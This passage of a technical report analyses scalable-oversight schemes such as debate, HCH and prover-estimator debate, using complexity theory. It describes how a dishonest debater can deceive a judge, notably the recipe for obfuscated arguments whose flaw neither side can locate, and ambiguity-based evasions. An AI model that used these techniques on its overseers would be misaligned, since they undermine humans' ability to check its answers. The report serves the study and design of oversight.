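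Recursive reward modeling and approval-based amplification reach the same complexity class as weak HCH because H can turn both into HCH. As *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains, H can use M to compute H(q, M), then score M higher the closer M's answer is to that result. The best possible M then satisfies M(q) = H(q, M), as in HCH, so the strategies for HCH also work for these two proposals.

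In Hubinger's list, weak HCH is therefore two classes above imitation learning and one above debate, but Irving and colleagues expected debate and amplification to have similar power. Both positions are correct because they assume different limits. Irving and colleagues compared polynomially long games with polynomially deep recursion, while Hubinger keeps the debate polynomially long but puts no limit on the depth of the HCH tree.

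That difference comes from the requirement that H run in polynomial time. In HCH the requirement applies to each copy separately, so a chain may contain exponentially many copies. In debate one judge reads the whole transcript, so it also limits the number of statements. The list ranks the methods as their designers described them, but it is not evidence that consulting copies is inherently more powerful than hearing two sides.

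### Giving debate the same room

For a fair comparison with weak HCH of unlimited depth, a debate can have any number of rounds, but each judge sees only one round and a polynomially long summary of the position. Different judges can handle different rounds, just as different copies of H handle different questions.

Under these rules, debate also reaches EXP. The debaters argue about the history of a Turing machine, using the cell-by-cell questions from the HCH proof:

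1. Alice claims that cell x holds a certain symbol at time t.
2. She states what cells x − 1, x and x + 1 held at time t − 1.
3. The judge checks that the machine's rule would turn those three contents into the symbol she claimed. If it would not, she loses.
4. Bob picks one of the three statements to dispute, and it becomes the claim for the next round.
5. At time 0, the judge compares the claim with the original input.

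If Alice's first claim is false and the rule check succeeds, at least one of her three statements must be false. Bob disputes a false one, and the dispute moves back one time step per round until it reaches the input, where the judge can see that Alice's claim is false. If her first claim is true, she can tell the truth in every round, leaving Bob no false statement to dispute.

When the earlier machine that checked whether two digits were the same runs on the input 11, cell 1 holds a 1 at time 2. Suppose Alice claims that it holds an X. To support this, she says that cell 1 already held an X at time 1 and that the head was elsewhere. Bob disputes that cell 1 held an X at time 1, so Alice has to say that it held one at time 0 too. The judge looks at the input and sees a 1 in that cell, so Alice's claim about time 0 is false.

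HCH would have asked about all three cells at every step, whereas the debate follows only one. Both go back through the same number of steps, which may be exponential for a machine that runs for exponential time. Filling in a table of positions, like the table of answers for HCH, shows that debate under these rules cannot solve anything outside EXP, so the two methods match again. The 1981 theorem of Chandra and colleagues would also lead one to expect this, since their alternating machines are games between a player who chooses the "existential" branches and one who chooses the "universal" ones.

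Irving and colleagues consider a judge who sees only part of a debate, following just three of its 100 statements at a time. They find that debate still reaches PSPACE with such a judge if the statements have polynomial length, but they worry that human judges limited in this way may be weaker or make more mistakes.

### Chess with and without a limit on moves

Chess shows how much the length of a game matters. On a standard board it is a finite problem, so complexity theorists study it on an n × n board and ask whether White can force checkmate from a given position. The survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes the version that Fraenkel and Lichtenstein analysed in 1981. Each side has one king, and the numbers of queens, rooks, bishops and pawns grow with the board, but the proof does not need knights.

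The answer depends on how many moves White may take. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (2020) collects the results for "mate in k":

- If k is a fixed number, the problem is in P.
- If k is polynomial in the size of the board, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as Storer proved in 1983.
- If k is exponential or unlimited, the problem is EXP-complete by Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem, which makes it one of the hardest problems in EXP.

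The first line matches HCH of constant depth, not debate with a fixed number of rounds. A chess player has only polynomially many legal moves, just as a copy of H does when choosing a question, whereas a debater has exponentially many possible statements.

The proof for unlimited chess starts from a game about formulas. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) describes this game. Each player owns some true-or-false variables and must flip exactly one of them per turn. Each player also has a losing formula, which they must avoid making true. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein represented each variable with a small group of chess pieces and arranged the board so that White can force a win exactly when the first player can win the formula game.

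TQBF is also a game about variables, but players set each variable only once, so a game with n variables ends after n moves. In the flipping game, a player can change a variable back. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, and a winning strategy may have to pass through a great many of them. This is why TQBF is in PSPACE and the flipping game is in EXP, even though a position in either game can be written down in polynomial space.

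Debate and HCH can both solve chess within these limits. Two debaters can play the game while the judge checks that the moves are legal. In HCH, a copy that receives a position asks about the position after each legal move. It combines the replies with OR when White is to move and with AND when Black is to move. As before, each question carries a counter that falls at every step, so every chain of questions ends. If there is no limit on moves, the counter can start at the number of possible positions, because a shortest forced win never needs to repeat a position. An n × n board has at most about 2 × 13^(n²) positions, so the counter needs only polynomially many digits.

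Other board games show the same pattern. *Playing Games with Algorithms* reports that n × n checkers is PSPACE-complete if the rules allow only polynomially many moves between jumps, and EXP-complete otherwise. Each move in Othello fills a square, so a game can't have more moves than the board has squares, and n × n Othello is PSPACE-complete without any extra rule.

### Cross-examination and exponentially long objects

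Debate can decide harder problems without extra rounds if Bob can hold Alice to answers she gave in private. The idea came from experiments with people. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debates on physics puzzles in which the dishonest side kept using ambiguity to avoid being refuted. In one, a debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The debater took "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when the opponent questioned whether the displacement increased, but the ice together with the air when the opponent questioned whether the water would spill over.

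Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice from the moment she made her claim. That copy doesn't know what has happened in the debate since, or what other copies have said. Bob can question several copies and show the judge the answers that help him, so Alice must either settle every detail of her argument in advance or risk contradicting herself.

The three-colour problem from the table of classes shows how this leads to NEXP. A small circuit specifies which of 2ⁿ points have a link between them, and Alice claims that three colours can cover the points so that no linked pair matches. Her evidence is a list of 2ⁿ colours, far too long to state. The debate goes as follows:

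1. Bob names two linked points.
2. One copy of Alice gives the colour of the first point, and a separate copy gives the colour of the second.
3. The judge uses the circuit to confirm that the points have a link, and Alice wins if the colours differ.

In an ordinary debate, Alice would hear both questions and could invent two different colours. Here, neither copy knows which other point Bob has named, so their answers behave like one fixed list of colours. If a valid colouring exists, Alice answers from it and Bob cannot find a linked pair with the same colour. If none exists, every list gives some linked pair the same colour, and Bob names that pair. If the copies answer at random, Bob can ask several of them about the same point and show the judge that they disagree.

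With n = 100, Alice commits to about 10³⁰ colours and the judge looks at two of them. The colouring problem is NEXP-complete, so the judge can use the same method for every problem in NEXP by first translating it into a colouring problem. HCH with a message cap probably cannot do this if every chain has to end, because it would have to find the colouring in exponential time.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the gain with a machine whose tape is longer than the debate transcript. In an ordinary debate, Alice cannot write out the full tape as it stands at the halfway point, and a short description may fit exponentially many tapes. After a couple of halvings, she can interpret the description one way if Bob attacks the first half and another way if he attacks the second. A copy of Alice from the start of the debate can answer questions about individual cells without knowing which half Bob intends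 to attack, so her answers commit her to a single tape.

The method requires Bob to know Alice's list before he chooses a pair. An almost valid colouring might have only one bad pair among 2¹⁰⁰ points, and Bob would almost certainly fail to find it by asking polynomially many questions. Barnes and colleagues therefore make the strong assumption that the debaters are copies of the same system and that each knows everything the other knows.

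A dishonest Alice therefore wants her list to be unpredictable to Bob, who is a copy of her, but her own copies must agree on it without a private way to coordinate. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose if they choose different moves. They suspect that this game has no equilibrium. If so, "optimal play" is not well defined, and the NEXP result depends on assuming that Bob knows Alice's answers.

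If only Alice faces cross-examination, NEXP is also an upper bound. Her answers to every possible question form an exponentially long certificate, and an exponential-time algorithm can check it by playing out every way the debate might continue. If Bob faces cross-examination too, debate can also solve the problems in coNEXP, because he can commit to a certificate that the answer is no and Alice can look for a flaw in it. So under the rules in *Writeup*, where both debaters face cross-examination, the NEXP entry in Hubinger's list is only a lower bound unless NEXP equals coNEXP, which hardly anyone expects.

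HCH with a deterministic, self-consistent M could solve only the problems in both NEXP and coNEXP, because M needed a certificate whether it answered yes or no. In debate, a "no" answer doesn't need its own certificate, because Bob only has to find a flaw in whatever Alice offers.

### Debate with pointers

Pointers remove the remaining limit on how much Alice can commit to. Suppose she claims that a program halts. She stores a finite table with a row for each time step and a column for each tape cell, and gives the judge a pointer to the entry where the program halts. The judge can read the entry at a pointer and move the pointer one place up, down, left or right.

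Bob then gives the judge a pointer to an entry he says is wrong. The judge reads it, moves up to the previous row, and reads the three entries that determine it. If the machine's rule gives a different entry, Alice loses. Bob may also point to the top row, where the entries should match the program's input. The judge finds the column by moving left until the table ends. If that takes more moves than the input has symbols, the entry should be blank.

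If the program halts, Alice can store its true history, and Bob has no error to point to. If it never halts, any table that ends in a halting state must contain an error. Debate with pointers can therefore solve the halting problem, and every other problem in RE, while the judge reads only a few entries. If only Alice can store a table, debate solves exactly the problems in RE, because a program can search all finite tables for one that Bob cannot refute.

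When every chain had to end, strong HCH could solve only problems in R. Debate can solve more because Alice must produce a finished table before Bob replies, and she cannot produce a correct one if the run never finishes. However, no program could always play this game optimally, because running the debate would then decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

As in strong HCH, moving a pointer has to count as a single step, however long its address is. The judge also has to trust that the system moves the pointer correctly.

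The table below compares the two methods. Messages and statements have polynomial length throughout, apart from text behind pointers. In the HCH column, every chain ends, except in the row on consistent answers.

| Limit | HCH | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number k of levels or rounds | P | Level k of the polynomial hierarchy |
| About log n levels or rounds | Within quasi-polynomial time | Between the polynomial hierarchy and PSPACE |
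| Polynomially many levels or rounds | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Any number of levels or rounds, with polynomial work in each | EXP | EXP |
| Consistent answers to exponentially many separate questions | NEXP ∩ coNEXP, if M is deterministic | NEXP, if only Alice faces cross-examination |
| Pointers to text of any length | R | RE, if only Alice can store a table |

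## Why the human must be treated as a black box

Debate needs two AI systems with opposing interests, and HCH needs a tree of copies. A theorem about interactive proofs seems to make both unnecessary. In an interactive proof, one powerful prover tries to convince a verifier who has only polynomial time but can flip coins. IP is the class of problems with a protocol that lets an honest prover convince the verifier whenever the answer is yes, while any prover almost always fails when the answer is no. Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, so a single untrusted AI system could convince a weak supervisor of any answer that polynomially long debate or polynomially deep HCH can reach.

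The theorem is true, but its proof requires the verifier to do something with the problem that nobody can do with a person.

### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Take the false statement about truth values from the introduction to TQBF:

∃x ∀y: x differs from y.

In a debate, Bob would refute the claim by setting y equal to x. Without Bob, the verifier could try random values, but in a formula with 100 variables a lie may show up in only one of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The proof avoids this by replacing the formula with a polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere, so checking a random point will very probably expose the lie.

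The translation writes true as 1 and false as 0. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For "x differs from y" we can use

P(x, y) = x + y − 2xy,

which is 1 when the two truth values differ and 0 when they match. Unlike the formula, P also has a value when x is 5 and y is 7. To keep the numbers small, the verifier works with remainders after division by 101, so that −20 counts as 81. Because 101 is prime, these remainders form a finite field, a finite number system in which the usual rules of algebra hold.

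"For all y" multiplies the values at y = 0 and y = 1, which gives A(x) = P(x, 0) · P(x, 1) = x − x². "There exists an x" combines A(0) and A(1) by the rule for "or". Both are 0, so the whole statement has the value 0. In a long formula the verifier could not work out A, which depends on exponentially many combinations of the remaining variables, so the prover has to supply it. Suppose the prover claims that the statement is true:

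1. The prover cannot send the true A, which would give the value 0, so it sends A′(x) = x. The verifier confirms that A′ has degree at most 2 and gives the value 1.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. Since A′(5) = 5, the prover is now committed to the claim that P(5, 0) · P(5, 1) = 5. The correct product is 81.
3. The verifier asks for P(5, y) as a polynomial in y. The true one, 5 − 9y, doesn't give a product of 5, so the prover has to lie again and sends 5 − 4y.
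4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives −23, or 78. The verifier works out P(5, 7) without help, gets −58, or 43, and rejects.

The prover escapes detection only if a false polynomial matches the true one at the random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so the first false polynomial matches at no more than two of the 101 values and the second at no more than one. The chance of escape is at most 3/101, and a larger field makes it negligible. With many variables, the degree would double at each quantifier, so the full proof adds steps to reduce it, such as replacing x² with x, which has the same value at 0 and 1.

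### Where judgment stops the proof

The verifier catches the lie only because it can compute P(5, 7) for itself. Suppose the formula instead contains a person's judgment, O(x, y). For example, x might represent whether a holiday starts with a train journey, y whether it takes place in July, and O whether the person would approve of it. The person can answer four such questions, one for each combination of x and y. But a holiday whose train value is 5 and whose July value is 7 makes no sense, and any answer about it would have no reliable connection to the other four.

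The four answers do determine a polynomial. If the person approves only of trains in July and of other transport in other months, its value at (5, 7) is (1 − 5)(1 − 7) + 5 · 7 = 59. If they also turned down trains in July, the value would be 24. Every answer affects the result, so with 100 variables the verifier could need 2¹⁰⁰ answers. The prover could state the value, but the verifier would have no way to check it.

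No cleverer protocol avoids this problem for every oracle. Suppose the prover claims that the person would approve all 2¹⁰⁰ plans that 100 yes-or-no choices allow, and some protocol convinces the verifier when this is true. If the verifier asks the person at most a million questions, there must be a plan that it asks about with probability below 10⁻²⁴. If the person rejects only that plan, the claim is false, but a lying prover can send the same messages as before, and the verifier will almost certainly detect no difference. In a debate, Bob would name the rejected plan and the judge would ask the person about it, while in HCH the tree would ask about every plan.

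The claim about plans has the form of a coNP problem, in which a short certificate can prove any no answer. Here the certificate is the rejected plan. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proved that relative to almost all oracles (with probability 1 if coin flips decide the oracle's answers), IP does not contain coNP and so is smaller than PSPACE.

A theorem relativises if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle. The lecture note *random oracles* gives P ≠ EXP as an example that holds for every oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, and Chang and colleagues used it to refute the hypothesis that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without one. Failing to relativise doesn't make the theorem doubtful, but it does mean the theorem is of no direct use for a problem that contains a black box.

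### Irving's heuristic

The algorithm H has code that one could turn into a polynomial, but a person has no such code, so a result about H carries over to people only if it relies on H's answers and never on H's code. Irving made this a rule in 2025. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) quote the rule as stated by the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize".

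Irving presented the rule as a heuristic. He had not defined "non-relativising result" precisely, and he thought someone might find an application that breaks the rule. He would welcome that, since non-relativising methods are often stronger. The rule also applies only when the verifier is as opaque as a person. If a task has a fully specified check, an AI system can supply an algebraic proof with its answer.

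Relativising is also not enough to make a result useful. An oracle that everyone can query represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the machine's own intuition. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, describes a model with a second oracle to represent those limits.

Irving pairs each well-known theorem about provers with a scheme that reaches the same class and relativises.

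| Class | Provers in the theorem that does not relativise | Provers in the scheme that does |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One, who may lie | Two who compete |
| NEXP | Two who may collude but cannot communicate during the proof | Two who compete and can cross-examine each other |
| RE | Two who may collude and share entangled particles | Two who compete and can point into stored tables of any size |

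Babai, Fortnow and Lund published the NEXP theorem, MIP = NEXP, in 1991. MIP is like IP except that the verifier questions several provers separately. In the three-colour problem, the verifier could compare two provers' answers, but without Bob it would have to choose the points at random and almost certainly miss a single bad pair. The proof therefore encodes the list of colours with polynomials, so that one flaw changes most of the encoding. Chang and colleagues extended their own result to multi-prover proofs, so this method also fails for almost all oracles.

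The RE theorem, MIP* = RE, dates from 2020. Its provers can share entangled quantum particles, whose measurements can be more closely correlated than any prior agreement would allow. The theorem's proof also relies on finite fields.

In each row, the scheme on the right replaces the polynomials with an opponent who knows where the flaw is. These schemes therefore need two provers who compete and play optimally, whereas the theorems in the middle column hold even if every prover is trying to deceive the verifier.

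### HCH only asks questions

The HCH constructions also relativise, because their proofs use H only as a black box. The constructions still work if both the copies and the machine that the tree simulates have access to the person's judgment O.

In the halving strategy for PSPACE, if a machine step queries O, the copy that carries out the step makes the same query. The depth-first walk behind the upper bound can query O whenever the copy it is running does. Every query contains ordinary truth values or symbols, so O never has to answer a query about a plan whose train value is 5.

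With the oracle O, HCH with a message cap matches EXP only for machines whose questions to O are polynomially long, again assuming that every chain of consultations ends. In the cell-by-cell strategy, a copy that needs O's reply at time t can ask other copies what the machine had written in its question, assemble the question, and send it to O. But an exponential-time machine could write an exponentially long question, which no copy could ask. The restriction matters little when O is a person, who couldn't read such a long question anyway.

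The tree's proven advantage over a single H rests on P ≠ EXP. This advantage is less secure because, with an oracle, it depends on O. If O could already answer everything the tree could, the consultations would add nothing.

### A single prover for robust computations

Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid debate because it assumes that the two AI systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. Their paper *How to Avoid Debate* (ICML 2026) gives single-prover protocols for computations that consult an oracle. The protocols cover only two special cases because earlier work had shown that no such protocol could cover all computations of this kind.

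The first case is robust computation. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same, on every input, when someone changes at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers and recomputes any later questions that depend on them. The simplest protocol works like this:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question to the person with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from altering entries later.
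2. The prover shows, by a standard method for computations without oracles, that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks about 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the person.

If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. With ε at 5%, the verifier asks the person 40 questions, however many judgments the computation used. If the output is wrong, the verifier has about a 13% chance of missing every false answer, and asking more questions reduces that risk. The protocol can use non-relativising methods in step 2 because that step treats the person's answers as ordinary data. The protocol checks the answers themselves only by asking the person.

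This version is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time, who cannot break the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give two protocols that are secure against provers with unlimited computing power. One covers computations in which no question depends on an earlier answer. The other allows such dependence but needs more questions as the number of dependent layers grows. In every version the verifier has a short description of the computation, so the protocols don't cover tasks for which nobody can write the instructions. Chen and colleagues leave those tasks as an open problem.

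Robustness excludes more tasks than it may seem to. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with a long contract in which every passage has to be correct. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages, each question concerns one of them, and a single bad passage makes the contract unacceptable. For the task to be robust, the answers about each passage must make up more than a fraction ε of the total, because changing them can reverse the verdict. So ε is below 1/1,000, and the protocol above needs more than 2,000 questions, which exceeds the number of passages. Chen and colleagues suggest that asking several people and taking the majority could make a task robust. Majority voting helps with a single judgment, but it doesn't change the bound here.

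Single-prover protocols work less well for quantified formulas. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, with "there exists" and "for all" alternating, and the person judges the end of each of the 2¹⁰⁰ branches. Changing at most 2⁵⁰ of those judgments can reverse the result, because half of the quantifiers can be reversed by changing only one of their two branches. The verifier would need more than 10¹⁵ questions. These protocols therefore don't replace debate or HCH for PSPACE problems in general.

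A large vote is robust unless it is close. But *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier who only wants the result can sample the vote without a prover. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

Guan and colleagues improve on the robust protocols by letting the verifier return the AI system to a saved state before each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. This resembles cross-examination, but no opponent looks for an isolated flaw, so the computation still has to be robust. The protection fails if the system can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset.

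In their experiment, a small image classifier stood in for human judgment, and the computation took a majority over as many as 67 million of its answers. The verifier consulted the classifier about 80 times. However, the experiment used only votes that a verifier could sample on its own, on 50 images selected partly for their robustness. It shows that the protocol runs but gives little evidence that realistic oversight tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues also list whether they are as an open question.

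### Oracles with algebraic structure

The second case in *How to Avoid Debate* drops robustness and assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs to query the oracle only once, at a random point of the field. Chen and colleagues allow all parties to query the oracle at such points. The protocol is secure only against polynomial-time provers, and it relies on the assumed hardness of a lattice problem.

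A database can meet this condition because someone who has all its entries can extend them to a polynomial, but a person cannot, for the same reason that O(5, 7) has no answer. Guan and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP also still hold if the proof system has access to a low-degree extension of the oracle. The second case therefore assumes that the obstacle behind Irving's heuristic is absent.

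The robust protocols don't break the heuristic either, since they work for any oracle as long as the computation is robust. But they weaken an inference readers might draw from Irving's table, that a proof which treats the person as a black box must have competing provers. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a second exception. It proves that, for every classical oracle, several provers who may collude but cannot communicate can convince an ordinary verifier of the answer to any problem in BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers solve efficiently. BQP lies inside PSPACE and is probably much smaller, so this exception also covers only part of what two competing debaters can prove.

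## How much work the AI systems and the human must do

A theorem that a scheme solves PSPACE assumes that the AI systems play perfectly, however much work that takes. Anyone who wants to train a real system also needs to know how much work is required. Four quantities matter: how many questions the human answers, how much computing the honest AI system does, how much computing a dishonest one can do without gaining an advantage, and how long their exchange is.

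Let T be the total number of human steps that the copies in an HCH tree perform, where a step is a judgement that a person can make in one go. If people evaluate the whole tree, they make T judgements. At a minute each, a million judgements would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. An AI system could predict the judgements instead, with about T steps of computing, but checking every prediction would still require asking a person T questions. The record of the tree has about T entries. HCH has no opponent that a dishonest system would have to outwork. The system can follow the instructions except for changing a single answer, which takes no more work than answering honestly.

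### Checking one step out of T

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, cuts the human's share of this work to a constant. In its simplest form, the person always gives the same answer to the same question, and the debate has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the computation and writes down all T steps. Where the instructions call for human judgement, she writes what she predicts the person would answer.
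2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking the person at most one question.

As in the debate with pointers, if Alice is honest, Bob has no false step to name. If her final answer is wrong, Bob runs the computation himself and names the first entry in her record that differs from his, because that entry doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

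Each debater needs to run the computation only once. Keeping track of a position among T steps takes about log T digits, so the honest debater's work is O(T log T), meaning at most a fixed multiple of T log T. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power, but no amount of computing makes a false step pass the check. The transcript is still T entries long. If the judge had to read every message, the debaters could use the halving method instead, and the judge would read about log T configurations of the machine.

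The person answers questions only during training. When the trained system is in use, Alice and Bob still follow the protocol, but the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

### When the person's answers vary

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper also covers random answers. At each step, Alice states the probability that the person would say yes. She and a copy of Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines which answer the debate uses, so neither side can control it. Bob may stop the debate to dispute any probability. The judge then asks people that question many times and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's probability.

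The paper's example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study because she thinks there is a 3/4 chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, Alice wins when close to 3/4 of the raters find the flaw.

Small errors in many probabilities can add up, so the theorem assumes that changing every probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most K · δ. The number of human queries grows with K², and the honest debater's work grows with K² · T log T. The number of queries is independent of T, and the debater's work is proportional to T log T, only if K stays fixed.

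The contract with 1,000 passages fits this method as poorly as it fit the single-prover protocols. If the chance of approving each passage falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of approving them all falls to 37%. K is therefore at least 630, and K² is about 400,000, far more than the 1,000 questions needed to ask about every passage. The method saves queries on long computations only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

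With K equal to 1, the protocol as printed has the judge draw about 20 million answers to the disputed question. This number doesn't grow with T, but T would have to be enormous for the saving to be worthwhile.

### Reasoning that is too long to write out

Alice must write down every human step, which is infeasible for a tree with 2¹⁰⁰ copies. It may also be infeasible for much easier problems, because an AI system may have learned shortcuts that take a person many steps to justify.

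Suppose Alice can solve a problem in 1,000 steps of her own, each of which expands into 1,000 human steps. A complete human-readable transcript would have a million entries. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving consider a recursive debate that would avoid writing it. Alice writes her own 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, Alice expands only that step, and Bob disputes one of the resulting human steps. This takes about 2,000 entries, and more levels of recursion would reduce the number further, but Bob must know which of Alice's steps to dispute.

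### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between people about physics puzzles, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, although neither could find it. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Formal logic provides a recipe for one. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement B that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. She then makes two claims:

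- B implies F.
- If B implies F, then F is true.

Together, these claims establish F. If B is true, "B implies F" is false. If B is false, "B implies F" counts as true in logic, so the other claim is false. Either way, exactly one of the two is false, and Bob can't tell which without working out whether B is true. Alice can split both claims again in the same way, using new statements. A true claim splits into two true ones, so after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false.

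Suppose that Alice has 1,000 parts and that the false one is equally likely to be any of them. If Bob picks a part at random, he has one chance in 1,000 of picking the false one. The judge also has to consider the opposite case, in which all 1,000 parts are true and a dishonest Bob claims there is a mistake he can't locate. Suppose the judge initially considers the two cases equally likely. After checking 100 parts and finding no mistake, the judge should still give a 47% chance that one exists. After 500 checks the chance is 33%, and it takes 948 checks to bring it below 5%. By then the judge has read nearly the whole argument, so the debate has saved the judge almost no work.

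Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that each range contains none. Bob knows she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to identify a range that contains a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to defeat debate, since Bob might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They found no similar way to cast doubt on the physics arguments. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Irving thinks later oversight experiments have been too underpowered to detect the problem.

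The PSPACE and NEXP results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may flip coins. MA is probably far smaller than PSPACE.

### A limited model in the HCH tree

Barnes and Christiano expected obfuscation to limit iterated amplification as well. According to a reply under their post, a decomposition may include questions the model can't answer, and telling such a decomposition from a good one may require unpacking the whole tree.

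For example, suppose H is asked whether a large number x is prime, and H asks M whether each of 1,000 ranges contains a factor. Under ideal HCH this works, because the copies below test every candidate. Now suppose x is composite and only one range contains a factor. A trained system that can't factor x will answer no for every range, which is correct for all but one, and H will wrongly conclude that x is prime. If asked directly, the same system might have answered correctly by running the fast test. But in iterated amplification the system learns to predict H's conclusion, so training would replace its right answer with a wrong one.

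This M doesn't satisfy the HCH equation, but the violation is very hard to find. M outputs no for the range that contains the factor and for every smaller range inside it that does too. Its outputs match H's at every step until H tests the one number that divides x. A training process that samples questions would almost never reach that number. H could avoid the problem by using the fast test, but someone would have to know which way of splitting the question is sound.

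### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs. In their earlier post, Brown-Cohen and Irving suggested letting Bob plant a test question. He could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain range contains a factor of the product. If she wrongly said no, he could show that she was wrong.

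This works only if Bob can create questions that look like the real ones and whose answers he already knows. He can't do that for every problem. Many cryptographic puzzles ask for an input that a scrambling function turns into a fixed output, and Bob can't plant a solution without solving the puzzle himself. A reader also objected that Alice could answer "I don't know". That counts against her only if the planted question is about as hard as the real one, and the person who replied conceded that they didn't know how to formalise this.

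Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, relieve Bob of the need to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Each round goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

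Alice earns a reward when Bob's probability for a claim doesn't fit his probabilities for its subclaims and she has correctly named the direction of his error. If she names the wrong direction, she loses the same amount. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice also receives an initial reward that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

Bob can say that exactly one of the 1,000 parts is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He is then certain that the overall claim is false, even though he gives every part a 99.9% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks, his estimate is almost always off by only a tenth of a percentage point. To earn more, she would have to know which part is false.

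Bob therefore doesn't need the true answers, only probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob exists and needs only a limited number of calls to Alice's own strategy. Their proof builds him by correcting his estimates wherever Alice could detect an error. But nobody could run this construction, because it uses the true answers, so training would have to find such a Bob another way. The work Bob must do also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to spread 1,000 subclaims over several rounds.

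### What an honest Alice needs

An honest Alice is sure of her reward only if she knows the right answer to every subclaim in her argument and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the claim they support has at most probability ρ · ε of being wrong, regardless of how the errors are correlated.

Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. About 100 of those 400, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If a claim needs all of its q subclaims to be true, a single error is enough to overturn it, and ρ equals q.

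The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly with ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds in a debate. If an argument splits every claim in two for ten rounds and needs both halves each time, ρ is 2 and ρᵈ is 1,024, which is no better than checking its 1,024 parts at random. If each claim instead needs only a majority of its nine subclaims, and all nine are true, ρ is 1.8. Three rounds then cover 729 parts with a ρᵈ of about 6, but using nine subclaims multiplies Bob's work by about 134 million.

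Bob can defeat a correct argument from Alice if it is unstable. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims, but this doesn't help Alice win with false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof-checking program could handle mathematical subclaims, which often depend on every step of a proof, while debate handles claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Irving stresses that Alice's knowledge of the subclaims matters as much as stability. If she didn't need to know them, one could turn a problem into polynomials over a finite field, as in the proof of IP = PSPACE, and get plenty of independent evidence for any claim, but Alice might be unable to compute any of it.

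The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so it describes what training rewards but doesn't ensure a correct verdict in every debate. This report states the theorem as it appears in the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in an earlier preprint's definition of stability.

### How few bits the judge can read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, measures only the judge's work. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to pick the right winner when both debaters play perfectly.

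They first prove a bound for circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from two earlier bits. If a circuit with s gates computes the function, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits (rounding log₂ s up to a whole number). Suppose Alice claims that the answer is yes:

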